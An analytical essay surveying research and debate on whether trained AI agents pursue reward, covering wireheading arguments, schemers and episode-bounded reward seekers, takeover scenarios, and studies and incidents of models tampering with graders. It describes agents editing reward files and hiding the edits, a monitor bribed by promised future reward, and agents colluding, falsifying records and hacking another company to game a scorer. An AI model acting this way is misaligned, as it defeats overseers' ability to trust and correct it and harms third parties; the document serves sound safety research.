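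According to *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen put this case on Twitter to people who share Turner's view. They replied that the agent could start with a rough idea of what counts as success in a game and refine it, as people do. Cohen answered that if reward is the measure of success, finding out what causes success is the same as finding out what causes reward. They didn't respond, and he writes that he can't think of a valid rejoinder himself.

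The example does show that a successful agent would have to pursue the score. But the score on the screen and the reward in the update rule are different things, even when the two numbers always match. The agent sees the score and can use it to choose its next move, whereas the reward goes to the training program and the agent may never see it.

Cohen suggests in the interview that it might help to stop using the word "reward", because people mean different things by it. He uses it for any observation that the agent treats as evidence about its goal. Even if Turner is right that the training signal doesn't become the goal, the game-playing agent could still have a reason to tamper with the screen or seize control of it.

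Cohen thinks some of the remaining dispute is only about words. Turner's side would say that a chess program just wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that it is convinced reward comes only from winning. He prefers his wording because it draws attention to how strong a bias the program needs to ignore every other explanation of its reward.

### The monk and the drug

A commenter on Cohen's essay objects that an agent can understand where reward comes from and still not want it. A monk may realize that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because he also realizes that it would change what he cares about. Similarly, an agent might chase high scores because it likes games, enjoys competition or is oddly obsessed with points, and not because reward is its final aim.

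Cohen answers that his first four assumptions hold if the agent learns what raises its reward and then does it, whatever its deeper motive. He compares this to predicting that Edward Snowden would probably get caught and go to jail for a long time if he tried to enter the White House. We can predict that without knowing why he would try.

This is convincing once we know that the agent is trying to maximize its reward in the situation we care about, but the monk is a reason to doubt that it would be. A golfer who wants to play well and one who wants a good scorecard may practice equally hard, and nobody could tell them apart by their swings, but only the second is tempted to write down a false score. Similarly, an agent that likes winning and an agent that likes points would play Cohen's games identically until a game offered a way to edit the score.

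The monk already had values that the drug threatened, so his refusal doesn't prove that trained agents would refuse. An agent that had learned from thousands of games to treat the score as the measure of success might have no comparable values. Developers could reveal the difference by including some games in which the agent can edit the score. If edits counted towards reward, training would favor agents that made them. If edits reduced reward, training would discourage the ones developers noticed, but the agent might learn to avoid only edits that someone would catch.

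### Why most people don't wirehead

Both sides use people as an example, since people learn partly from reward but mostly don't devote their lives to triggering it. Turner thinks people acquire values, such as caring about dogs, through reinforcement learning, and that they then reject wireheading because it would make them stop caring about dogs.

Cohen thinks his opponents have misunderstood where human goals come from. People would be good evidence about artificial agents that get their goals only from reward if the human brain did too, but he argues that many human desires are innate. For example, people feel attracted to others before anyone has touched them romantically, so he concludes that past rewards can't have taught them the desire.

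Shard theorists, whose account of human values Turner helped develop, doubt that genes can specify many desires directly. A brain learns its concept of death, and genes can't encode in advance where the brain will store it. Researchers have a similar problem when they try to find the concept of a tree inside a trained network. Cohen accepts that specifying desires genetically seems hard, but says genes evidently do specify one for "member of the opposite sex".

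The commenter who brought up the monk says Cohen misread the theory, which does include reward circuits that genes hard-wire into the brain. The correction is fair and weakens Cohen's example. If such a circuit responded to certain faces or bodies, it could reward a teenager just for looking, and the desire could grow from there without any touch. Early attraction is therefore compatible with both accounts.

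Cohen suspects that people also have instincts that block easy ways of getting dopamine. Someone who is full could keep chewing food and spitting it out, but most people find this disgusting and pointless. More importantly, if genes build some goals directly into the brain, people don't learn those goals from an incoming signal, so they have no signal to fake.

If this is right, human restraint is little evidence about an agent that starts from nothing and gets all its goals from reward. But language models learn to imitate human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have tendencies that reward didn't create. Cohen's explanation of why people don't wirehead could therefore be a reason to expect that some language models won't either.

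It is also not clear that people care so little about reward. Turner says that if people had to choose between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without pizza, most would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. He expects intelligent trained agents to care about reward too, but less than they care about other things.

Readers raised the same issue in comments on his later essay, Turner (2025), *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. One reader thinks that many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably, and that they avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward over a lifetime. Another sees obesity as a weaker form of the same thing, since food companies have learned to make food more rewarding. An AI that set its own reward might not suffer the damage that puts people off drugs, so the comparison with drugs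 supports Cohen's view.

### What Turner changed in 2025

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that reward would have to become the main goal early in training, before the agent knew what reward was. In the 2025 essay, he withdraws this argument for language models, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They can have thoughts about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts.

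He gives two further reasons. Language models have read many descriptions of smart AIs that pursue reward at all costs, and might come to behave that way because they regard themselves as smart AIs. He has also become more optimistic about how easily developers can shape a model's goals, so they could probably make one prioritize reward if they tried. For example, they might tell it to maximize reward while it generates answers, then leave out that instruction when they train it on those answers.

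This is a substantial change, because the withdrawn argument was one of the main reasons to think other goals would come first. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimizer without such help. To prove him wrong, researchers would have to show a system that chooses reward over finishing the task more than 70 percent of the time, across many kinds of task, and tries to influence the reward signal itself. The behavior would have to come from standard training, not from instructions or demonstrations.

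He thinks the evidence so far supports him, including an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never rewrote its reward function. He attributes most of what people call reward hacking to models finding unintended ways to complete a task. In a forum comment as TurnTrout, he criticizes OpenAI researchers' analogy to people who cheat for money. He says those people already wanted money, whereas an AI doesn't start out wanting reward and may only be trying to pass the tests.

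Cohen doesn't seem to have moved in the other direction. The 2025 paper he wrote with Bengio and others still relies on the 2022 argument. In his new essay, Turner criticizes Bengio for claiming that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition, but the 2025 paper claims only that tampering is plausible.

One reader of Turner's essay asks why it matters whether an AI wants reward itself or only wants to do whatever scores well, since the two would act almost identically except when the AI could overwrite the reward value in the computer's memory. That exception is wireheading, where an AI that wanted only to pass the tests would gain nothing by changing the value, while one that wanted reward would change it and might then have something to protect. Another reader replies that developers who expected an AI that wants reward should worry less about whether training had instilled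 the wrong goal and more about making the reward function hard to tamper with.

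## The language model that seeks reward within one episode

Turner and Cohen disagree about whether training makes an AI care about reward at all. But developers train language models on bounded tasks, so even a model that cares about reward could come to want only a high reward on its current task. It might tamper with that reward if it got the chance, but it would have no reason to guard it after the task ended.

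Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such a model a *reward-on-the-episode seeker*. He compares it to an employee who wants good performance reviews for their own sake. Another employee might want good reviews to get a raise and buy a nicer house, and a third might just want to make good widgets. All three could do equally well at work. Carlsmith worries most about *schemers*, models that earn high reward in training because they expect this to bring them or other AIs more power later.

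A model that wants as much reward as possible over all time is a schemer under this definition if it does well in training to gain power later. Such a model is close to the agent in the reward-seizure argument. Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that a model wanting the reward it gets in training also wants reward forever.

Like Turner, he doesn't think that training a model with reward determines what its goal will be. But he thinks something close to reward is a natural guess, partly because developers can detect a goal such as curiosity by building tasks in which pursuing it lowers the model's reward.

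### How long an episode lasts

Carlsmith uses the term *intuitive episode* for whatever unit developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. His definition of a reward-on-the-episode seeker relies on the *incentivized episode*, the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode could be much shorter than six months but not longer, because no update to the model could depend on anything that happened after July 1.

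The incentivized episode can differ from what developers call an episode. Suppose that each day an agent can take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and its developers call each day an episode. If training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Carlsmith reports that Krueger and colleagues ran this test with simple agents in 2020. Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method learned to take the reward. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, learned to give almost 90 percent of the time, even though the algorithm was supposed to ignore reward on future episodes.

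Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as all the actions that share a reward with the current one. If developers reward a model for doing a task and then separately for confessing to any cheating, the confession is an episode of its own. If they give one reward for work spread over several conversations, those conversations form a single episode.

A model's goals can extend beyond the incentivized episode, even if developers have measured that episode correctly. A model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute windows might learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins for all time, and either goal could earn the same reward. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens a trillion years from now.

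### Whether the model would seize power

Carlsmith points out that if no AI could take over, or seize control of its reward, in less than six months, a model that seeks reward only within a shorter episode would have no incentive to try. A schemer might start preparing at once. If the reward seeker had evidence that another AI was planning a takeover, it would report the plan if that earned it more reward.

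Developers normally give a language model a single reward at the end of each episode. The model therefore doesn't have to keep a stream of reward going. It only needs the number to be high when the training program uses it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model expects a reward of $h$ for doing the task honestly. It can instead try to tamper, which brings a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the chance of success is $p$, tampering pays when

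$$p > h$$

A model that expects a reward of 0.95 from honest work should tamper only if tampering is more than 95 percent likely to succeed. The earlier agent with a 10-period episode needed similar odds before it would try to secure its channel. But if the task is nearly impossible and the model expects only 0.05 from honest work, a 1 in 10 chance is enough. Models may therefore have the strongest incentive to tamper on tasks they can't do.

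A short episode does little to stop a model from quickly tampering with its reward, but it removes the model's reason to spend years protecting that reward. Several things could bring that reason back.

A model that seeks reward within one episode may have reason to seize resources if the episode is long. Suppose developers have a model run a company for a year and then reward it according to the profit. The model has months to gain money and computing power, and to learn how the accountants measure profit. It also has a reason to stop people from replacing it before the year ends. Carlsmith says that a model with a long enough episode can closely resemble a schemer. Redwood Research considers it unlikely that a model could disempower humanity while building one training environment, but finds this much more plausible if the model treats its whole deployment as a single episode.

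Suppose a model has an hour to fix some code and finds a bug that lets it overwrite the reward the training program is about to use. Redwood Research expects a reward-on-the-episode seeker to use the bug even if its code fails every test. The model has no later chance to wait for, and it may not care whether anyone catches it after the update. This makes early attempts easier to notice than a schemer's would be. A much more capable model could also lock out an engineer who might reverse the change before the update. It would need to hold on to the seized reward only until then.

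The model might also believe that someone will reward it after the episode ends. Suppose developers use one copy of a model to monitor another. The monitor should normally report any misbehavior, because it gets rewarded for accurate reports and doesn't care what happens to the other copy. But the other copy could promise to take over and then give the monitor's episode the maximum reward. Keeping the promise would take a victorious AI almost no effort. The monitor would still care only about the reward for its own episode, but that reward could arrive years later.

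Redwood Research is unsure how worrying this is. The monitor might be too short-sighted to respond to such a distant incentive, and developers could delete the record of its actions so that nobody could train on it later. Accepting the promise would also mean giving up the reward for reporting. If the monitor expects 0.9 for an honest report and no reward can exceed 1, it should accept only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the other copy will win and deliver the promised reward. A model that didn't think of reward as limited could accept a promise of a larger reward at much worse odds.

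Carlsmith describes a stranger version in which the model comes to believe that it is probably in a simulation run by AIs that have already taken over, and that these AIs reward it for helping with a takeover. Carlsmith considers this highly speculative. It requires controversial assumptions about how the model reasons, and the model would have to conclude that such AIs run the simulation, rather than humans or someone else.

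A model might even want the reward recorded for its episode never to be changed. It would then have a reason to keep power indefinitely, even if the episode lasted only an hour. Carlsmith doesn't count this as true reward-on-the-episode seeking, but he considers it close enough that he warns developers about going back to edit rewards.

### Alex and the edited rewards

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), imagines a company called Magma that trains a powerful neural network, Alex, on many difficult tasks, such as developing software and writing novels. People judge the results, and their feedback determines the reward. Her argument that this could end in a takeover goes roughly like this:

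1. Magma rewards Alex for work that looks good to people.
2. Alex comes to understand people and its own training well enough to predict what they will reward.
3. People make mistakes, so Alex sometimes gets more reward by misleading them. Training favors what Cotra calls "playing the training game", in which Alex makes its behavior look as good as possible and knowingly disregards what the researchers want when that conflicts with reward.
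4. Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on research that people can't follow closely.
5. The copies become able to take over the computers that record their rewards, which would bring more reward than doing more good work.
6. People would try to undo this, so Alex has a reason to stop them for good.

The first three steps require only a model that wants reward on its current task. Step 5 requires the model to care about reward over a longer period, because the takeover has to pay off within that period. Step 6 requires an even longer period, since a model that cared about only one episode would have no reason to stop people permanently. Carlsmith thinks Cotra doesn't distinguish clearly enough between wanting reward on the episode and wanting it for all time.

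A model that seeks reward within one episode could still have a reason to take over if its rewards can be edited later. Magma wants Alex to be good at long-range planning, but it can't wait a year to reward each hour of work. It could give Alex a provisional reward straight away and correct it as the results came in. Alex might then learn that its reward for an hour's work can change long afterwards. Taking over the datacenter might earn low rewards at first, but Alex could raise them once it was in control.

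This works only if Alex cares about the recorded number. Training might instead have taught it to care about what people were rewarding, such as not hurting anyone. Alex would then gain nothing from changing the record, and a takeover would probably involve the harm it wanted to avoid. Cotra argues that Alex would try to seize control even if reward wasn't its motive, but the possibility of editing rewards doesn't support that claim.

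Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argue more broadly in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a network could learn goals, whether reward or something else, that generalize beyond the situations it was trained on, and could seek power to pursue them. On this view, a model trained only on hour-long tasks might still have a goal that takes years to achieve.

### Why training might favor reward

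In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published the *behavioral selection model*, a way to compare the motives that training might produce by working out which patterns of thought would cause training to keep them. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes a chain of cause and effect in which a pattern leads the AI to act, the action earns reward, and the reward strengthens the pattern. The pattern then influences what the AI does in deployment, which could eventually bring it long-term power.

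A motive can aim at any point on this chain:

- A *kludge* is a collection of narrower aims, such as flattering the user and passing the tests, that together earn high reward in training.
- A *fitness-seeker* aims at reward itself, or at something close to it, such as having influence in deployment.
- A schemer aims at something further along and wants reward only as a means to it.

In the ideal case, all of these motivations lead to the same behavior in training, so differences in reward can't explain why one emerges and another doesn't. Redwood Research gives two reasons to take fitness-seekers seriously. First, as Turner acknowledged, broad training may favor a single goal that works in every task. Second, a schemer has to keep working out that reward is useful for its real goal, which may be wasted effort if it never changes what the schemer does in training. That extra reasoning could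 disappear, leaving only the desire for reward.

The same reasons apply to goals close to reward. A model might care only about the reward that follows a single action. If developers give one reward at the end of the episode, this model would behave exactly like a reward-on-the-episode seeker in training. But it might be less likely to take over, since it could hardly do so in one action and would have to rely on its later actions to continue the attempt. Or a model might want developers to deploy it, even if it had to give up some reward. Redwood Research calls such a model an influence-seeker.

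Developers could try to tell a reward-on-the-episode seeker from an influence-seeker or a schemer with what Carlsmith calls an "honest test". They might give the model real control over its reward in an isolated computer, tell it so, and see what it does. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its reward to the maximum, because it doesn't care if the developers then scrap it. An influence-seeker or a schemer has a reason to behave well.

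The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model may have good reasons not to trust its developers. If the developers train a model that fails the test until it passes, they may get a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers, or an influence-seeker that is harder to detect. Redwood Research thinks a company in a race might take this risk, since its other options would be to deploy a visibly misaligned model or to fall behind.

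The behavioral selection model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says this reflection might be the main cause of the AI's motives. An AI that reflected for long enough might decide that the boundary between episodes is arbitrary. The behavioral selection model is therefore a better guide to an AI that has just finished training than to one that has been working and keeping notes for months.

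Models that want reward may want it beyond the current episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) tentatively estimates a 55 percent chance that near-future models that want reward for its own sake would want it only on the current episode. It estimates a 25 percent chance that they would want reward more broadly and hide this to keep training from changing their goals, and a 20 percent chance that they would want it more broadly without hiding it.

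The text a model learns from tends to refer to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, so the model might start out with the broader goal of getting reward for all of them. Training on confessions would push it toward the narrower goal, because a model that covered up cheating to protect future rewards would get less reward for its confession. Both goals aim at reward, so a small change to the model might turn one into the other. No experiment supports the exact percentages, but a 45 percent chance of the broader goal is far too high for developers to assume that a reward-seeking model will stop caring about reward when the episode ends.

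### Changing what a model believes about its grader

There is some direct evidence that training can make a language model more responsive to what it thinks will be rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers wanted or what its grader, the automated process that scores its work, would reward.

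The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then got coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
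|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A fixed habit of finishing tasks, learned in training, can't easily explain this alone, since it wouldn't depend so strongly on what the model believed about its grader.

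In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. Training a model to exploit one kind of flaw may therefore make it more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

The results don't meet Turner's challenge. Breaking the promise also finished the task, so the model didn't have to choose between reward and the task, and it didn't try to influence the reward signal. The results also don't show that o3 was a reward-on-the-episode seeker, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include a model that pleases its grader only to avoid modification. They didn't measure how far ahead the model was looking, so a schemer could have produced the same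 results.

### When no more reward is coming

Developers may stop training a model and deploy it. If the model wanted reward on the current episode, there is now no reward to get. Højmark and colleagues describe the approval it was seeking as "undefined" when no grader is present, and Redwood Research also considers the outcome ambiguous.

The model's next actions depend on what it learned to treat as reward. Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "reward", which are hard to tell apart during training because they mostly lead to the same behavior. The predictions in this table are for a model that seeks only reward.

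| What the model wants | What it would probably do after training | Reason to seize power |
|---|---|---|
| The reward it will actually get | Try to get its work into a new round of training, or carry on from habit if it can't | Only if this could bring reward back |
| The reward it would get if developers used this episode for training | Behave as it did in training | Same as in training |
| A high score by the standards of the old reward process | Keep doing what would have scored well | Unclear, since no running process is left to seize |
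| A high score from whatever process people use now | Work out what that process rewards | Yes, if it could control the process |
| A high number in a database | Get the number written and stop anyone from changing it | Yes, with no time limit |

The first row comes closest to the self-limiting view. If the model can't bring the reward back, all its actions are equally good, as they were for the agent in *AIXIjs* that had reached its tile. But it might not sit still, because training has left it with strong habits. It could go on answering questions and writing code.

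Carlsmith thinks training is less likely to produce a model that sticks to an old reward process than one that follows whatever process is in use. If developers change the process and keep training, a model that still aims at the old one will lose reward. Unfortunately, the less likely model is the safer one, because it has less reason to interfere with the new process.

The second row may be the most likely outcome for a model that can't be certain training is over. Redwood Research describes models that always act as though they are in training, however strong the evidence against it. Such a model would do better in training than one that sometimes mistook training for deployment and reduced its effort. But this advantage may be small if the model sees convincing evidence of deployment only once it is deployed.

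If the model also wants something besides reward, its behavior can depend on whether it considers the odds that it is in training. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that developers will train on its current conversation. If they do, doing the work well will earn it 1 unit of reward. Doing something else would satisfy another desire, worth 0.05 units either way. A model that takes the odds into account expects only 0.01 units from the work, so it follows the other desire. A model that always assumes it is in training compares 1 with 0.05 and does the work.

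Whether that is good depends on the other desire. Once it believed nobody was scoring it, a model with some real concern for people might do more careful safety research, while a model with a slight wish for long-term power might start to act on that wish.

Developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by continuing to score and train the model while it works, so that the current episode always has a reward. Like the offers in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, continued scoring would give a reward-seeking model a legitimate way to get what it wants. But it would also leave the model a reward channel to tamper with, and basing the scores on months of work would lengthen the model's episodes.

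## Language-model agents that interfered with their own scoring

Researchers have given a few language models the chance to change their own scores, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents looked for such a chance without permission. These cases bear on two parts of the dispute: whether the models were aiming at the score, and what they did once they could influence it.

### Models that graded themselves

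In the simplest experiment, a model grades its own answer and the grade is its reward. David Demitri Africa and Hans Ethan Ting ran this experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained them in three ways:

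- In the control version, the reward was an outside measure of how good the answer was.
- In the "honest" version, the model also graded its answer, but the grade had no effect on its reward.
- In the "selfgrade" version, the model's grade was its reward.

The last two versions used the same grading prompt, so a difference between them should come from whether the grade was the reward. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation, which is the average grade minus the average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative otherwise.

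Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control version. The accuracy measure, ROUGE, counts how much of the wording matches a reference summary, and even good summaries score well below 1. Some of the 0.55 may therefore reflect ROUGE's strictness rather than overconfidence. The extra 0.37 is better evidence because both versions were scored with ROUGE.

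Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best policy for a reward maximizer. Suppose one action always brings a reward of 1, and honest work brings at most $r$, which is less than 1. If $Q$ is the total discounted reward from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards, then

$$Q(\text{inflate}) - Q(\text{work}) \ge 1 - r > 0$$

This holds for every discount factor, so myopic and patient agents alike would inflate their grades. But the proof assumes that the agent can always inflate its grade, so nothing can take the reward away and the agent has no reason to protect it. The experiment has the same limitation, so it can't show whether the models would have sat idle or seized resources to protect their reward.

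The result also doesn't show that the models wanted reward. They were trained with REINFORCE, so a model that sometimes gave itself a high grade would come to do it more often, just as the robot would after pressing its button once by accident. The method compares each reward with a running average of recent ones, so once almost every grade is near the maximum, training does little to strengthen the behavior further.

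Mistral still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add together. But correct answers earned no reward by themselves in this version, so Mistral may have kept an ability it already had.

### Editing the reward file

In an earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first tasks rewarded flattering users by agreeing with their politics, and later ones rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then let the model edit a file that appeared to calculate its reward during training, which they had never trained it to do.

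The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 trials, though the first model's rate would have produced about 137 cases. The earlier cheating therefore made tampering more likely, but it stayed rare. Training the model to be harmless barely changed the rate, while training it not to flatter people reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

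The samples look less sinister than the numbers alone. In *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, a forum discussion of the research, one commenter points out that the reward file returned −10 whatever the model did. In many samples, the model concluded that the file was broken, tried to repair it and told the user. Another commenter checked 25 samples and judged that the model had a bad motive in 14, but that it both clearly had one and concealed the edit in only six. One of the researchers agreed to add a note that several of the seven cover-ups involved honest confusion.

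The file also couldn't plausibly have been the one used to train the model. Turner treats the rarity of these edits as evidence for his view, but a model that recognized the file as fake would have had little reason to edit it even if it wanted reward.

In one sample, a model did reach what it took to be a fixed high reward. It set the reward to 15, noted that every action would now earn 15, and typed nonsense words for a while. It then decided it had had enough fun and returned to the user's original question. This is close to the idle wirehead of the self-limiting view, except that the model did not stay idle. In another sample, the model told the user that its edit should give it a higher score on its next episode. A higher score then would be of no use to a model that cared only about the current episode, but a single remark in such a confusing setting is weak evidence of a longer horizon.

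### How cheating spread to other behavior

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study from Anthropic, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so.

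A desire for reward explains only part of this behavior. Sabotaging a safety tool might help a model keep cheating, but cooperating with malicious actors has no obvious connection to its reward. The model may instead have learned that it was the kind of system that breaks rules, and acted accordingly.

The effect of the prompts supports this explanation. According to The Decoder's headline, strict instructions not to hack made sabotage and lying more likely. If a cheat works equally well under both prompts, a pure reward maximizer has no reason to become more malicious under the stricter one. But a model that cheats despite a clear prohibition is also learning to disobey.

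In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi argues that developers can prevent some of this spread by changing how they present the cheating during training. He says a model can learn how to do something bad without becoming the kind of model that does it, if training keeps the two distinct enough. He expects this to work on more capable models too, though not fully on a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

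The study shows that a model can come to interfere with people's control without having a reward to protect, so such interference is not always evidence of reward seizure.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills rather than an experiment on reward tampering. Some of the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of that AI evaluation organization and a Redwood Research employee, examines what the agents were trying to do.

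OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program by using one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break into this way, which they hadn't intended. OpenAI didn't tell the agents which tasks were impossible.

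OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce their flags without using the specified flaw. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent the next few days trying to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their records and interfere with the grading. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped data stored there would reveal how the scorer worked.

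OpenAI hadn't set up the check that the agents treated as a threat. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

METR used an AI system to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since an agent might want the records to learn about the scorer.

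METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a model has the most reason to tamper on tasks it can't do.

One agent decided against tampering after a similar calculation. It had planned an experiment on the scorer, but it already thought its flag would probably pass. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5 percent of cases and might carry a more than 20 percent risk of failure. It abandoned the experiment minutes before submitting its work.

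The incident counts against the idea that easy rewards make an AI harmless. Bach's AI hacks its reward because that is easier than doing the task. These agents also tried to get the score without doing the task, but they harmed another company in the process. They turned a simple cheat into a large attack because they wrongly believed the scorer had an extra defence. Developers who repair hackable rewards face a similar danger, because each repair can leave a route that is harder and more harmful.

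### Reward, success or habit

People have explained the agents' behavior in at least three ways: the agents were pursuing reward, trying to succeed at the task, or repeating behavior learned in training.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's early account was that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and that a Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A reader of an essay by one of METR's investigators on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly suggests that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, in which case communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator would be useful steps.

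This explanation works only if success means getting a pass. Many agents were convinced that their tasks were impossible and tried to make it look as though they had done them. An agent that wanted to break into the program by the specified route would gain nothing from a false record of having done so. By August, OpenAI was calling the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

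Pursuit of the score fits better, but the agents weren't necessarily pursuing reward. They were in an evaluation, so passing may never have led to any reward in training. A reward-seeking model might have behaved this way if it always acted as though it was in training, but so might a model that had learned to get past graders without caring about the reward that followed.

The incident also doesn't meet Turner's challenge. The agents with impossible tasks couldn't choose between finishing the task and getting the score. They did try to influence the scoring process, which is part of what Turner asks for, but only on one kind of task rather than many.

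Some agents gave up their own chance of a pass to help others. They ran experiments that could wreck their own runs so that the rest could learn more about the scorer or the target programs. Many had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag by an illegitimate route and believed the scorer would fail them for it. But one agent with a very large remaining budget worried that it was throwing away its chance. Other agents urged it on, and it eventually reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

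A model that cared only about reward in its own episode should help others only when doing so doesn't reduce that reward, but a model that wanted reward for all its copies could have a reason to give up reward in one run for the sake of hundreds of others. There is also a simpler explanation. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may also have collaborated where OpenAI didn't want them to.

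Other evidence suggests that the behavior came from training. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company says the behavior behind the attack emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, and considers it a failure of alignment as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An agent that repeats a behavior from training doesn't need to work out again how that behavior serves a goal.

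The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify their written reasoning, even though a scorer that could see the full record would see the reasoning too. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that because OpenAI tries not to train on this reasoning, the models may have learned to write it without regard to who reads it. A careful planner would probably have tried to hide its reasoning, whereas a system with a habit of pleasing graders might hide only what graders had judged before.

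But habit alone can't explain everything. The agents already had flags that would have passed, and held back because of what they believed about the scorer. They were responding to what they thought would score well, like the versions of o3 that changed their behavior when researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader. The best explanation is probably that training gave the agents a strong tendency to seek a pass, which they pursued with considerable planning. Whether they valued reward itself remains unclear.

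Finding out would require looking at how the tendency arose. METR wants investigators to ask whether such behavior comes from particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own investigation didn't cover this. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes changes to pretraining and reinforcement learning as well as stronger network security, so the company seems to expect that better security alone won't be enough.

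### Whether any agent protected its reward

The reward-seizure argument predicts more than cheating, but none of these studies or reports describes an agent securing its reward for the long term.

In the closest example, from a footnote in METR's report, two agents promised to watch over an altered target program for each other, so that it would survive if one of them crashed. They hoped the program would get them a pass, but it hadn't worked yet, and they needed it only until they submitted their tasks. The agent that started the message board also passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and more budget left. This kept the project going, but it doesn't show that either agent wanted a lasting reward.

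METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to avoid detection by the people who could stop them. The agents did often discuss how to get around automated security checks, usually when a check blocked their next step. A few agents considered reporting what others were doing, but none did.

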